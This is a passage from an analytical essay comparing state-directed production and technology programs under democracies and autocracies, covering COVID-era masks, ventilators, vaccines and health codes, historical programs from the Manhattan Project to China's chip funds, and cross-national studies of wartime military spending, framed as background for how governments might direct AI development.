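China produced 76 million masks on February 25, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China's daily mask output exceeds 70 million units* (2020). Xinhua's *China's daily mask output exceeds 110 million units* (2020) puts output on February 29 at 116 million, 12 times the February 1 level. These figures are rough, since official output exceeded official capacity on both dates, but production almost certainly rose sharply within a month.

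The state combined orders with a guarantee. Early in February the central government promised to buy surplus supplies, which removed the risk that demand would collapse after companies had paid for machines. The United States had given its wartime carmakers the same kind of guarantee. China already made half of the world's masks before the pandemic, so machines, fabric and skilled workers were close at hand.

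Ordinary masks are also easier to make than N95 respirators, which filter much finer particles. N95 output rose less than threefold in February, from about 600,000 a day to 1.7 million by official figures. Converted factories also often made poor products. In March the Netherlands recalled about 600,000 Chinese masks from its hospitals because they fitted badly or had faulty filters. By late April Chinese inspectors had seized 89 million substandard masks. Beijing tightened its export rules at the end of March, which improved quality but delayed shipments. Daily output therefore overstates how quickly China delivered masks that worked.

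American production rose much more slowly. According to *Defense Production Act* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the Federal Emergency Management Agency still had unfilled requests for 15.8 million surgical masks and 2.7 million medical respirators in September 2020. The agency did not expect the supply of respirators to meet demand until January 2021. China was faster by many months for a simple product that it already made in bulk.

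### Ventilators under the Defense Production Act

The United States did far better with ventilators. In March 2020 governors feared that hospitals would run out, and the national stockpile had only about 16,660 ready to send. General Motors and Ventec, a small ventilator maker near Seattle, held their first conference call on March 17. Within a week GM had worked out where to get every part, and on March 25 crews began preparing a plant in Kokomo, Indiana, according to Just Auto.

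Two days later, after price talks had stalled, President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order GM to accept federal contracts and give them priority. *How GM's ventilator plan went from Trump praise to doghouse within days* (Krisher, 2020) notes that the company already had hundreds of people on the project. The government signed a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators on April 8. Mass production started on April 14, four weeks after the first call, and GM delivered the last ventilator on August 31.

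GM had started preparing the plant without an order, so the order can't have made GM comply much sooner. It may have helped to end the argument over price. Priority status probably mattered more among GM's suppliers, because a company with a priority-rated order can require its suppliers to put that order ahead of others. The law also protects suppliers from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

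The government placed nine such rated contracts for about 181,000 ventilators in all. Ford and General Electric made 50,000 ventilators of a much simpler design for about $6,700 each, compared with about $16,300 each for GM's.

The US government had ordered roughly twice as many ventilators as experts in May thought the country would need, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full* (2020). Doctors had also become wary of ventilators because so many patients on them died. In late August the government had 108,000 in its stockpile and 12,000 in hospitals, DispatchLIVE (2020) reports. It soon cancelled orders for nearly 69,000 more.

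Buying too many ventilators was a reasonable precaution in March, when nobody knew how bad the outbreak would get. But GM shipped only about 600 in April, when the first wave peaked, so even this very fast conversion came too late for the emergency that prompted it. A government that redirected an AI lab could make the same mistake if it locked in the task on the first day and the threat then changed.

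Officials also had trouble tracking use of the act. By September 2021, agencies had used it and similar measures more than 100 times, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). The federal purchasing database had no field to show whether a contract had a pandemic priority rating, which made it hard to tell how well the ratings worked.

### Operation Warp Speed

The vaccine effort was closer to a race, because nobody knew in early 2020 which design would work. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 10. On May 15 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of its health and defense departments. The program backed six vaccines built on three technologies.

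| Developer | Technology | First US authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | December 18, 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | viral vector | February 27, 2021 |
| Novavax | protein | July 13, 2022 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | viral vector | none |
| Sanofi and GSK | protein | none |

*An mRNA vaccine gives cells genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus. A viral vector carries similar instructions inside a harmless virus. A protein vaccine contains the piece itself.*

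If the government had picked one of the six at random, it would have had a one-in-three chance of a vaccine by the end of 2020. Two picks would have raised the chance to 60 percent, and three to 80 percent. Experts would have done better than chance, but perhaps not by much, since no company had ever brought an mRNA vaccine to market. The pandemic was killing more than 3,000 Americans a day by January 2021, so the money spent on vaccines that failed or arrived late was small compared with the harm of waiting. Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy does best in this situation, although here one government funded all the competitors.

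The program saved time by overlapping steps that companies normally do in sequence. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how some phases of the human trials overlapped with each other and with animal studies. Companies also built up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, which they could afford to do because the government took most of the risk. It paid Moderna up to $955 million for development, then agreed to buy 100 million doses. Pfizer took no federal development money, but in July it accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if the vaccine was authorized and delivered.

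Both mRNA vaccines prevented about 95 percent of symptomatic cases in their trials, and regulators authorized the first one 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome sequence. Much of this speed came from work done before the pandemic. Researchers had studied mRNA for decades, and government scientists had already worked out how to stabilize the spike protein of a related coronavirus.

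Compulsion played a secondary role. Vaccine makers used priority ratings to get scarce supplies, such as filters and the plastic bags that line production tanks, and other buyers had to wait. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked President Biden to lift what amounted to an embargo on raw materials. American officials replied that they had not banned any exports.

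Delivery was the weakest stage. The government had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but only about 2.8 million had received a dose, partly because it had left giving the shots to states that had little money to prepare. At a contractor's plant in Baltimore, a mix-up of ingredients ruined enough Johnson & Johnson vaccine for up to 15 million doses. Like the shell plant in Texas, the Baltimore plant had money and orders but could not reliably make the product.

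### China's vaccines

China started using vaccines sooner. It approved one for its military in June 2020 and began emergency use among civilians on July 22, about six months after the sequence came out and before any large trial had produced results. By November the state-owned manufacturer Sinopharm said that nearly a million people had received its vaccines. China gave its first general approval on December 30, less than three weeks after the FDA's first authorization. China was therefore ahead mainly because it was willing to vaccinate people before the evidence was in. That risk turned out well because the vaccines proved safe.

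Sinopharm and the private company Sinovac both made their vaccines from inactivated virus, an old method that their factories could scale up quickly. China gave about 2.8 billion doses at home by the end of 2021 and exported large quantities. The vaccines were less effective than the mRNA ones. In a large trial in the Middle East, Sinopharm's main vaccine prevented 78 percent of symptomatic cases. Sinovac's prevented 51 percent among health workers in Brazil and 84 percent in a smaller trial in Turkey.

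In April 2021 George Gao, the disease-control chief who had first heard about Wuhan from social media, told a conference that the protection from existing vaccines was "not high". After his remarks spread online, he told a state newspaper that people had misunderstood him.

The weaker vaccines still saved many lives. A study of Hong Kong's outbreak in early 2022 found that two doses of Sinovac's vaccine prevented about 70 percent of severe and fatal cases among people over 60, compared with 89 percent for BioNTech's. With three doses, both prevented about 98 percent. The choice of vaccine therefore mattered less than giving old people three doses, which China did badly.

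China also backed several vaccine technologies. Its official plan covered five, including mRNA, and the Shanghai company Fosun bought the Chinese rights to BioNTech's vaccine in March 2020. Regulators allowed its use in Hong Kong but never approved it for general use on the mainland, and they did not explain why. They authorized the first Chinese mRNA vaccine in March 2023, 38 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Regulators may have wanted to protect domestic producers, though Chinese companies also lacked experience in making mRNA at scale. China could quickly expand a familiar method but was more than two years slower with mRNA.

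### Health codes and exposure notification

Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, introduced a health code on February 11, 2020, through Alipay, the payment app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant. Tencent launched a version in Shenzhen at about the same time through WeChat, its messaging app. Residents filled in a form, and the system combined their answers with official records and travel data to show a colored square on their phones. Green allowed free movement, yellow usually meant 7 days of quarantine, and red usually meant 14. Guards checked the color at subway stations, offices and housing compounds.

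By early March about 200 cities had adopted the Alipay version. All four stages had taken a few weeks, partly because nearly everybody already had one of the two apps. The companies were also willing, since the codes brought them users and goodwill with local governments. The case therefore doesn't show how quickly China could have overcome a company's refusal.

The quick rollout left problems that lasted for years. Cities and provinces set their own rules, and officials in one place often rejected a green code from another. Users whose code turned red could rarely find out why. During a lockdown in Xi'an, the city's system crashed on December 20, 2021, and again on January 4, so people could not show the code they needed to get around.

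On April 10, 2020, Apple and Google announced a system for warning people who had been near an infected person. Each phone broadcasts random codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio, and stores the codes it receives from nearby phones. If a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, other phones check whether they have received any of that user's codes and, if so, warn their owners. Neither the companies nor the government gets a list of who met whom.

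Apple and Google released the software on May 20, less than six weeks after announcing it. Health authorities then had to build apps using it, and many hesitated. Germany launched one in June, but the United States never had a national app. In August, Virginia became the first state to offer its own, and about half of the states eventually followed.

Britain and France first wanted their apps to use central databases, which would have told health officials more about how the virus was spreading. iPhones restrict apps' use of Bluetooth in the background, and France publicly asked Apple to relax this restriction, but Apple refused. France launched its own app anyway, and few people used it. Britain tested one on the Isle of Wight, found that it detected only about 4 percent of nearby iPhones, and abandoned it in June. It launched an app based on the Apple-Google system in England and Wales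 on September 24, five and a half months after the companies announced the system.

These governments were elected and faced public health emergencies, yet two American companies decided what their apps could do. This clearly illustrates Mann's remark that capitalist democracies are feeble in relation to dominant groups. The companies did have a serious reason, since any opening they made for France would also have been available to governments with worse intentions.

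The British app worked fairly well after its launch. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant et al., 2021) covers its first three months, when about 16.5 million people, 28 percent of the population, used it regularly. The app sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6 percent of the people it warned later tested positive, similar to the rate for contacts found by human tracers.

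Wymant and colleagues estimated the number of cases the app prevented in two ways. A model based on how many people it warned, and how many of them probably stayed home, gave 284,000. A comparison of neighboring areas with different levels of use gave 594,000. The second method is less reliable because people who install such an app may be more careful in other ways, although the study adjusted for differences such as poverty. Even by the lower estimate, an earlier launch would probably have prevented many infections. No estimate isolates the effect of the Chinese codes as well, because China used them alongside lockdowns, border closures and mass testing.

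Chinese officials could also use the codes for purposes unrelated to disease. In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. When depositors traveled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in June to demand their money, their codes turned red, and some ended up in quarantine. An official inquiry found that local officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, many of whom had never entered the city. After an outcry that reached even state media, the city punished five officials. The design that made the Apple-Google system slower and less informative also prevented this kind of abuse, because the system had no central record of users and could not stop anyone from moving.

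### Leaving zero-COVID

China's policy of stamping out every outbreak, known as zero-COVID, worked well for two years. By the end of 2021 the country had reported fewer than 5,000 deaths, compared with more than 800,000 in the United States. Then the Omicron variant spread too easily for the policy to contain it. In spring 2022 the government locked down Shanghai, a city of 25 million, for about two months.

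China's leaders kept spending on mass testing and quarantine instead of using the time they had gained to prepare an exit. In May 2022 they vowed to fight anyone who doubted or denied the policy, and when the head of the World Health Organization warned that the policy was unsustainable, censors deleted posts about the warning. The government could confine a whole city to its apartments, but in November only 40 percent of people over 80 had received a third vaccine dose. This was partly because it had offered vaccines to working-age people first, and many old people then saw little reason to take the risk of vaccination.

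In late November a fire killed ten people in an apartment building in Urumqi, where many residents blamed lockdown barriers for blocking their escape, and protests spread to several large cities. On December 7 the government abruptly dropped most of its controls, in winter, while pharmacies were running out of fever medicine. Infections were already rising quickly, so the policy may have been close to failing anyway. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over the next five weeks. A later study in *JAMA Network Open*, which extrapolated from obituaries at Chinese universities and from internet searches, estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months.

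Even by that estimate, China would have had fewer deaths per person than the United States, about 1.3 per thousand compared with more than 3. Delaying the spread also helped, because by the time the virus swept through China, the variant was milder and most people had some protection. Working out how much of the gap comes from the type of government would take comparisons across many countries.

New Zealand, which had followed a strategy similar to China's, began to abandon elimination in October 2021 and reopened in stages as its vaccination rate rose, with very few excess deaths. But Vietnam, also a one-party state, gave up zero-COVID that same month, 14 months before China did. One-party rule alone therefore can't explain why China was slow to change course. Xi Jinping had presented zero-COVID as proof that China's system was superior, which made it harder for officials to tell him that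 the policy had stopped working.

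## The record of state-directed technology programs

China developed older types of vaccines quickly and mRNA vaccines slowly, which fits a common claim that state command succeeds at catching up with known technology but fails at invention. Authoritarian and liberal-market governments have both run large technology programs since the 1940s, so there are enough cases to test the claim. Because these programs lasted for years, they resemble an AI race more closely than mask production did.

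| Program | Start | Result | Cost | Was the method known? | Who chose the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD war research, US | June 1941 | Radar, fuzes and penicillin by 1945 | $7.4 billion | No | Many contractors |
| Manhattan Project, US | December 1941 | Bomb test, July 1945 | $2 billion | No | One authority, which tried several |
| Atomic bomb, China | January 1955 | Bomb test, October 1964 | $4 billion | Mostly | One authority |
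| Hydrogen bomb, China | Late 1960 | Bomb test, June 1967 | – | In part | One authority, which tried several |
| Satellite, China | 1958, again in 1965 | Launch, April 1970 | – | Yes | One authority |
| Apollo, US | May 1961 | Moon landing, July 1969 | $25 billion | In part | One agency, after an open argument |
| Ryad computers, Soviet bloc | 1967 | First machines, 1972 | – | Yes | One authority |
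| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 | Missed its main goals by 1992 | $400 million | No | One ministry |
| Electric cars, China | 2007 | Met sales target in 2021 | $230 billion | In part | Competing firms, with state guidance |
| Chip funds, China | 2014 | Advanced phone chip in 2023, still behind | Over $150 billion | Yes, by foreign firms | Many funds and firms |
| CHIPS Act factories, US | August 2022 | First funded project finished, June 2025 | $39 billion | Yes | Firms |

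*Costs are approximate and in the money of the time, except that the OSRD figure is in 2020 dollars.*

### Building the atomic bomb

In May 1942 the scientists leading the American atomic bomb effort had five possible methods for making the explosive material. They could not tell which would work best, so they recommended trying all five. The army took over that summer and dropped some of the methods, but it still built several kinds of uranium plant and reactors to make plutonium.

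The bomb designers at Los Alamos also had a second option. In July 1944 they concluded that their main design for a plutonium bomb, which fired one piece of the metal into another, would go off too early and fizzle. They turned most of the laboratory over to implosion, which a small group had been studying since 1943, and tested it successfully a year later.

General Leslie Groves had extraordinary authority over money and materials in the Manhattan Project, but he used it to pay for rival methods, much as Operation Warp Speed later did with vaccines. The project is therefore a poor argument for having a state pick one method. Groves also relied on companies' consent. DuPont agreed to build and run the main plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

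The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) managed the bomb project until the army took it over, and it ran much of the country's other war research. It signed over 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). Gross and Sampat observe in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to repeat the wartime success often cite the Manhattan Project instead of OSRD. OSRD is probably the better guide for a government with many problems to solve, because it assigned problems to laboratories that already knew the field. With penicillin, American officials backed both producing the drug from mold and making it by chemical synthesis. Synthesis failed, but by the Normandy landings companies were producing enough from mold for the Allied troops.

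Mao Zedong's government decided to build a nuclear bomb in January 1955, when three countries had already tested one. The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb in 1957, refused to hand it over in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960, while China was in a famine. In 1962 China's leaders set up a commission under the premier, Zhou Enlai, which could overrule ministries to get whatever the program needed. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimate that the program cost slightly more than China's defense budgets for 1957 and 1958 combined.

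China took 117 months from deciding to build an atomic bomb to testing one, compared with 43 for the full-scale American effort. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, took 69 months to build its own. The Soviet Union took 48 months from August 1945, although its spies had obtained the American design. These figures give no sign that state command makes even copying an existing technology quick, but they don't show that party-states are slow either, because China was much poorer than the others and lost its main helper halfway through.

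The Chinese hydrogen bomb is better evidence for state command. China tested it 32 months after its first atomic bomb, while the same step took the United States 87 months, Britain 61 and France 102. The comparison slightly overstates China's speed, because its theorists had begun work in late 1960 and knew that such a bomb was possible. But other countries kept the design secret, so they still had to work it out themselves. They split into groups to try different approaches, and in autumn 1965 a group under the physicist Yu Min found one that worked.

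China's satellite program was less steady. Mao called for a satellite in 1958, but the government soon shelved the project and did not revive it until 1965. Zhao Jiuzhang, the physicist who had led the work, died by suicide in 1968 after being persecuted in the Cultural Revolution. China launched its first satellite in April 1970, two months after a small university-led team launched Japan's.

### Reaching the Moon

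The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person in orbit in April 1961, so a command economy can develop new technology as well as copy it.

The Soviet Moon program went badly, partly because it was less unified than the American one. Rival design bureaus promoted their own rockets, and the leadership did not commit to a landing until August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy did. The main Soviet rocket, the N1, failed on all four launches.

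NASA had a single goal and a deadline, but it took time to choose a method. Most of its engineers wanted either to land one large spacecraft or to assemble a ship in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at one of NASA's research centers, argued for leaving the main ship in orbit around the Moon and sending down a small lander. In November 1961 he bypassed his superiors and wrote to one of the agency's top officials. NASA adopted the idea in July 1962. An engineer in a more fearful organization might not have sent that letter, though Soviet designers also lobbied their leaders fiercely.

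### Copying IBM and trying to leap past it

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union designed and built several families of computers. The best known was the BESM-6, a fast scientific machine. Most of these families could not run each other's programs. IBM had just solved this problem in the United States with the System/360, a range of large and small machines that all ran the same software.

Soviet planners announced a range of computers called Ryad in 1967 and seem to have made the final decision to follow IBM's System/360 design in 1969, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*. They hoped this would save time and money, but the study found the program at least three years behind schedule. The first machines went into production in 1972, two years after IBM had announced the System/360's successor. Engineers who copy a finished machine start several years behind its designers and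 have to start again when the next one comes out.

Copying also changed the careers of Soviet designers. Some civilian computer lines ended, and their engineers moved to Ryad. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, was among those who opposed the decision to copy, and Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* describes the political and personal struggles over it. Original design continued mainly in scientific and military computing.

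The decision had advantages. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* credits IBM's standards with improving Soviet disks, tapes and other equipment, which had often been incompatible with foreign models. Soviet researchers also found that programs for IBM's design needed much less memory. The bloc eventually built more than 15,000 of the machines. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) calls them backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable economic importance. Ryad gave Soviet offices usable computers, but it also made it very unlikely that the country would lead in computing.

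In 1982, Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to move beyond IBM with computers that could reason and converse. The ministry and its advisers bet on logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them, and on special hardware to run it. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so fast that few customers wanted the special machines, and writing enough rules by hand proved impractical. Systems that learn from data eventually achieved what the project had hoped for.

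The same ministry had done well with a clearer target. From 1976 to 1980 it organized rival Japanese firms to develop better methods for making memory chips, and by the mid-1980s Japan led the world market. The two programs seem to have had different results because this one aimed to catch up with existing technology while the other tried to invent something new. Regime type can't explain the difference, since both took place in a democracy.

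### Paying for chip factories in China and the United States

China created its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. It has since raised about 680 billion yuan ($94 billion), according to Bamboo Works' *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*. Provinces and cities added their own money. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff study for a US congressional commission, reports that state-led investment passed $150 billion by 2024.

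Some of the money disappeared or went to hopeless projects. The worst known case is HSMC, a company that a district government in Wuhan co-founded in November 2017. Its main backer introduced himself as Cao Shan, a vice president of TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer. According to Gan's *Out of bargaining chips*, he was really Bao Enbao, who had only finished primary school and had borrowed the name of his family's driver. He never paid the 1.8 billion yuan he had promised, but the district put in billions.

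HSMC used the money to hire engineers and a respected former TSMC executive, Chiang Shang-yi, as chief executive. It also bought an advanced chipmaking machine, then mortgaged it without telling Chiang. In July 2020 local officials announced that the project had run out of money. Caixin's *Chief Executive Quits Troubled $18.5 Billion Chinese Chip Champ* (2020) described the project as close to collapse. HSMC never opened its factory, and Taiwan News reported that it dismissed its remaining staff in February 2021.

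There was also corruption at the national level. In 2022 investigators began a crackdown centered on the Big Fund, which led to a suspended death sentence for Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup (Caixin, *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption*, 2025). The government still started a third round of the fund in 2024, almost as large as the first two combined (Fortune, 2024). The third round could reflect the soft budget constraint, or a sensible decision to keep funding a slow project that would eventually succeed.

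The results since then partly support the more favorable reading. In 2023 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, surprised foreign experts by making a 7-nanometer phone chip for Huawei with older equipment than TSMC would use. By the summer of 2026, SMIC had quarterly revenue of $3 billion and was using 93.7 percent of its capacity, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), published in Chinese state media, reports that Huawei also brought forward its next AI processor by three quarters, to early 2027.

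China is still well behind in advanced chips. A teardown of a newer Huawei phone chip showed a significant efficiency gap (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). In July 2026, fifteen Chinese chip designers were competing for SMIC's limited advanced capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). It is hard to say how much of this record is due to the fund, because American export controls kept the best equipment out of China but also gave SMIC customers who would otherwise have bought from TSMC.

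The United States was slower to hand out money but vetted recipients more carefully. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, with $39 billion for factories. The Commerce Department announced its first final award 25 months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Some companies postponed their plants while they waited. But the vetting may also have prevented losses. Wolfspeed, a chipmaker with preliminary terms for $750 million, filed for bankruptcy in June 2025 without having received a final award, though the delay may have made its finances worse.

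Labor and demand, as well as money, affected how fast companies built factories. TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory by a year because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment. Intel postponed an Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030, citing demand, while TSMC moved its second Arizona factory forward from 2028 to 2027 because customers wanted AI chips. The program completed its first project, an Arizona factory, in June 2025, MeriTalk reports. TSMC had started building in Arizona in 2021, before the law passed, so the 34 months from the law's passage to completion understate how long a new factory takes.

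By April 2026 the US government had paid out $13.1 billion of $31.2 billion in CHIPS awards, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). That total overstates progress, because $7.9 billion of it went to Intel after the Trump administration dropped the company's remaining construction milestones in exchange for shares. The other companies had received about 22 percent of their awards, though none had missed a binding deadline.

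The change of administration did more damage to research. Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion of awards, including one for a national chip research center that had already signed up 200 members. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning time were lost when the approach to the center changed. Elections make such reversals more likely, although a party-state can also stop and restart a program, as China did with its satellite project.

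### Made in China 2025, target by target

In 2015 China announced Made in China 2025, a plan to lead in ten industries, and a semi-official handbook set more than 250 specific targets. Blaugher and colleagues conclude that China broadly met its goals in about half of the industries. The table gives some of their findings.

| Industry | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electric and hybrid cars | 80 percent of the Chinese market | About 91 percent in 2024 |
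| Space | Explore the surface of Mars by 2021 | Landed a rover in 2021 |
| Space | Complete a space station by 2020 | Completed in 2022 |
| Drugs | 5–10 new drugs approved abroad by 2025 | 7 approved in the US |
| Industrial robots | 70 percent of the Chinese market by 2025 | 52 percent |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | 80 percent of the Chinese market by 2025 | About 33 percent |
| Chips | 50 percent of Chinese demand by 2020 | 16.6 percent |
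| Passenger jets | Deliver a 150-seat jet by 2020 | Delivered in 2023 |
| Trains | 40 percent of sales abroad by 2025 | 16 percent |

Other assessments of Made in China 2025 reached very different results. The South China Morning Post counted more than 260 goals and found over 86 percent achieved, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Most targets of 'Made in China 2025' plan achieved*. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China found dominance in only three of the ten industries, according to a University of Jena summary. The first method gives a minor goal as much weight as advanced chips. The second ignores large gains by companies that are still in second place, and a missed target can also hide such gains, as when Chinese firms nearly tripled their share of the robot market but fell short of the goal.

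Electric cars are the clearest success. BYD, now the largest maker, sold 69,222 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and 4.27 million in 2024. The battery maker CATL held nearly 38 percent of the world market in 2024, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Made in China 2025* (2026). Beijing started promoting electric cars in 2007, partly because foreign companies had a smaller lead in them than in gasoline engines. It subsidized buyers and makers, and from 2015 to 2019 only cars with Chinese-made batteries qualified.

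The Chinese state chose to promote electric vehicles, but many companies competed on design and price, and Tesla's Shanghai factory forced local suppliers to improve. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that government support totaled about $230 billion from 2009 to 2023. Most of the companies were still losing money in 2025.

Meeting a target doesn't prove that the plan worked. In 2015, China was already on course to dominate shipbuilding, and it took over most of the world's commercial drone market even though the handbook set only vague goals for drones. A high market share also doesn't show whether subsidized firms became more productive.

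### Catching up and inventing

State command of technology has both succeeded and failed, under authoritarian and democratic governments. Soviet planners failed to catch up with IBM, and China has spent decades trying to match foreign jets and advanced chips. Yet the Soviet Union reached space first, and China developed its own hydrogen bomb faster than three democracies had. Democracies also used command to produce some of their greatest inventions, but in Japan's Fifth Generation computing project, a democratic government chose the wrong method.

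Blaugher and colleagues offer a better explanation for the Chinese cases. China did well where progress came from improving production and where foreign firms were weak or shared their technology, but badly where a few foreign companies guarded decades of know-how, as in jet engines and advanced chips. The leading makers of both also keep improving. A bomb program has an easier target in one respect, since a working bomb remains useful even if another country has a better one.

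Trying several methods also helped state-directed programs in both authoritarian and liberal-market states, including the Manhattan Project, the Chinese hydrogen bomb program and the electric car industry. Rivalry alone is not enough, though. The Soviet Moon program failed because its competing bureaus divided a limited budget and nobody settled on a plan in time.

### Failures that nobody counts

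These lessons come from programs that people remember, and failures are easier to forget. Few people now mention the American attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which cost about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 and never produced one. Authoritarian states can also hide their failures. The Soviet government denied for two decades, until 1989, that it had tried to land people on the Moon. A Chinese investor told the news site 36Kr, which Gan cites, that local governments that discover chip fraud "swallow their pride, absorb the losses, and stop talking about it".

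Hidden failures can make an authoritarian state's record look much better than it is. Suppose an open country and a closed one each run 20 programs, and five succeed in each. If the open country publishes all 15 failures and the closed one hides ten, researchers will see a success rate of 25 percent in the open country and 50 percent in the closed one. The bias can also work the other way, since secret military programs in a closed state may succeed without outsiders learning of them.

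Selection also partly explains why the most famous technical successes of democracies were state-directed. People call something a program when a government ran it, so they compare the Manhattan Project with Apollo and leave out private inventions. A telephone company's laboratory produced the transistor in 1947, and researchers at Google produced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017.

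There was also no private market for an atomic bomb or a Moon landing, so no company would have paid for either. AI, by contrast, has paying customers. Four American technology companies invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centers, which is more than the whole Apollo program cost after adjusting for inflation. A government might still want to direct an AI project for security or control, but a lack of private funding is no longer a reason to do so.

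## Statistical comparisons of democracies and autocracies

Comparing only a few countries cannot separate the effect of government type from the effects of wealth, geography and luck, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many countries. They have used records of military budgets, war outcomes, pandemic rules and economic growth.

### Military spending in wartime

*Keeping the Schools Open While the Troops are Away* (Carter and Palmer, 2015) compares government spending in all states from 1950 to 2001. When autocracies fought other states, they raised military spending and cut social spending more than democracies did, and they reversed both changes more sharply after the war. Carter and Palmer's explanation is that elected leaders depend on ordinary voters, who value schools and pensions, while dictators can often stay in power with the support of an elite that hardly uses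 them.

Governments can also pay for a war by raising taxes, borrowing or printing money. *How the Piper is Paid* (Carter and Palmer, 2016) found that recent democracies and dictatorships had both largely avoided raising taxes or printing money, and found little support for the common claim that democracies borrow more for their wars. The clearest difference was again that dictatorships cut more from the rest of the budget.

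*The Political Cost of War Mobilization in Democracies and Dictatorships* (Carter, 2017) found that between 1950 and 2001, democratic leaders were more likely than dictators to lose their jobs because they mobilized for war. This gives elected leaders good reason to hold back, and it fits Roosevelt's caution about mobilizing in peacetime.

*Dimensions of Democracy and Military Expenditure* (Orsun 2020) divides democracy into contestation (how far a government tolerates opposition) and inclusiveness (how much of the adult population can vote). The study covers 159 countries from 1950 to 2000 and compares each country mainly with itself in other years, which removes the effect of fixed differences such as location. In wartime, military spending as a share of GDP was about 30 percent higher at the lowest level of contestation than at the highest, and about 38 percent higher at the highest level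 of inclusiveness than at the lowest. Orsun argues that leaders who face little opposition can save money and plan further ahead, while leaders who answer to many people have more reason to provide benefits everyone shares, such as victory.

These effects nearly cancel out when a country becomes more democratic in both respects. Orsun estimates that going from no opposition and few voters to full democracy would raise the wartime military share by only about 6 percent. The highest spender would be a state where nearly every adult can vote but nobody can oppose the government. Using a single combined democracy score, Orsun finds that the most democratic countries spent 7.8 percent less than the least democratic.

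The estimates are uncertain. The 30 percent figure has a margin of error from 13 to 47 percent, and only about 4 percent of the yearly observations, fewer than 200, come from countries at war. When Orsun tests contestation and inclusiveness separately, each effect shrinks by half or more. The two effects may mask each other, as Orsun's theory implies, but the result also depends on how the model is set up.

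Most of these wars were also small. On average, a war raised military spending as a share of GDP by about 9 percent in its first year, so a country spending 3 percent of GDP would increase that to about 3.3 percent. The American increase after 1940 was far larger. A dictatorship's advantage in small adjustments might not carry over to a mobilization of that size.

Military spending also doesn't measure output. The US Army's shell plant in Texas added to military spending for years without making a usable part. Russia pays much less for a shell than Western governments do, so if both bought the same number, the Western effort would look several times larger in budget figures. If a party-state ordered an AI firm to hand over its chips without payment, military spending would not rise at all.

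### Income, democracy and command in the world wars

The two world wars involved far larger mobilizations, but they provide few cases. *Why the Wealthy Won* (Harrison 2014) examines mobilization and economic development in both wars. An earlier working paper, *Correlates of Mobilization in the Two World Wars* (Eloranta and Harrison 2006), tests the role of wealth using 24 observations, each covering one country in one war. It measures how much total output grew or shrank compared with the last year of peace, since a country that produces more has more to send to the front.

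In one version of the regression, a country twice as rich as another did about 13 percentage points better. The effect nearly disappeared once the regression accounted for whether a country lay across an ocean or on the edge of Europe. Rich countries tended to be far from the fighting, so 24 cases are too few to clearly separate the effects of wealth and safety.

Output in the command economy was about 32 points lower than the other factors would predict. This estimate describes only the Soviet Union, which had lost much of its territory to the German army. It is compatible with the finding that the Soviet government moved resources to war unusually quickly, because a country can devote a larger share of its output to weapons even as its total output falls.

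The results for democracy are inconsistent. Using yearly figures, Eloranta and Harrison found that more democratic countries had weaker output growth in the First World War and stronger growth in the Second. In the fullest versions of another test, which covered nine countries in both wars, more democratic countries devoted a smaller share of GDP to the military, other things being equal. Eloranta and Harrison nevertheless give democratic institutions some of the credit for rich countries' advantage. Their final estimates, which better account for how each year's figures depend on the previous year's, include income but not democracy. The evidence that wealth gave countries an advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence that either type of government did, although it also depends on the method.

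### Who wins wars

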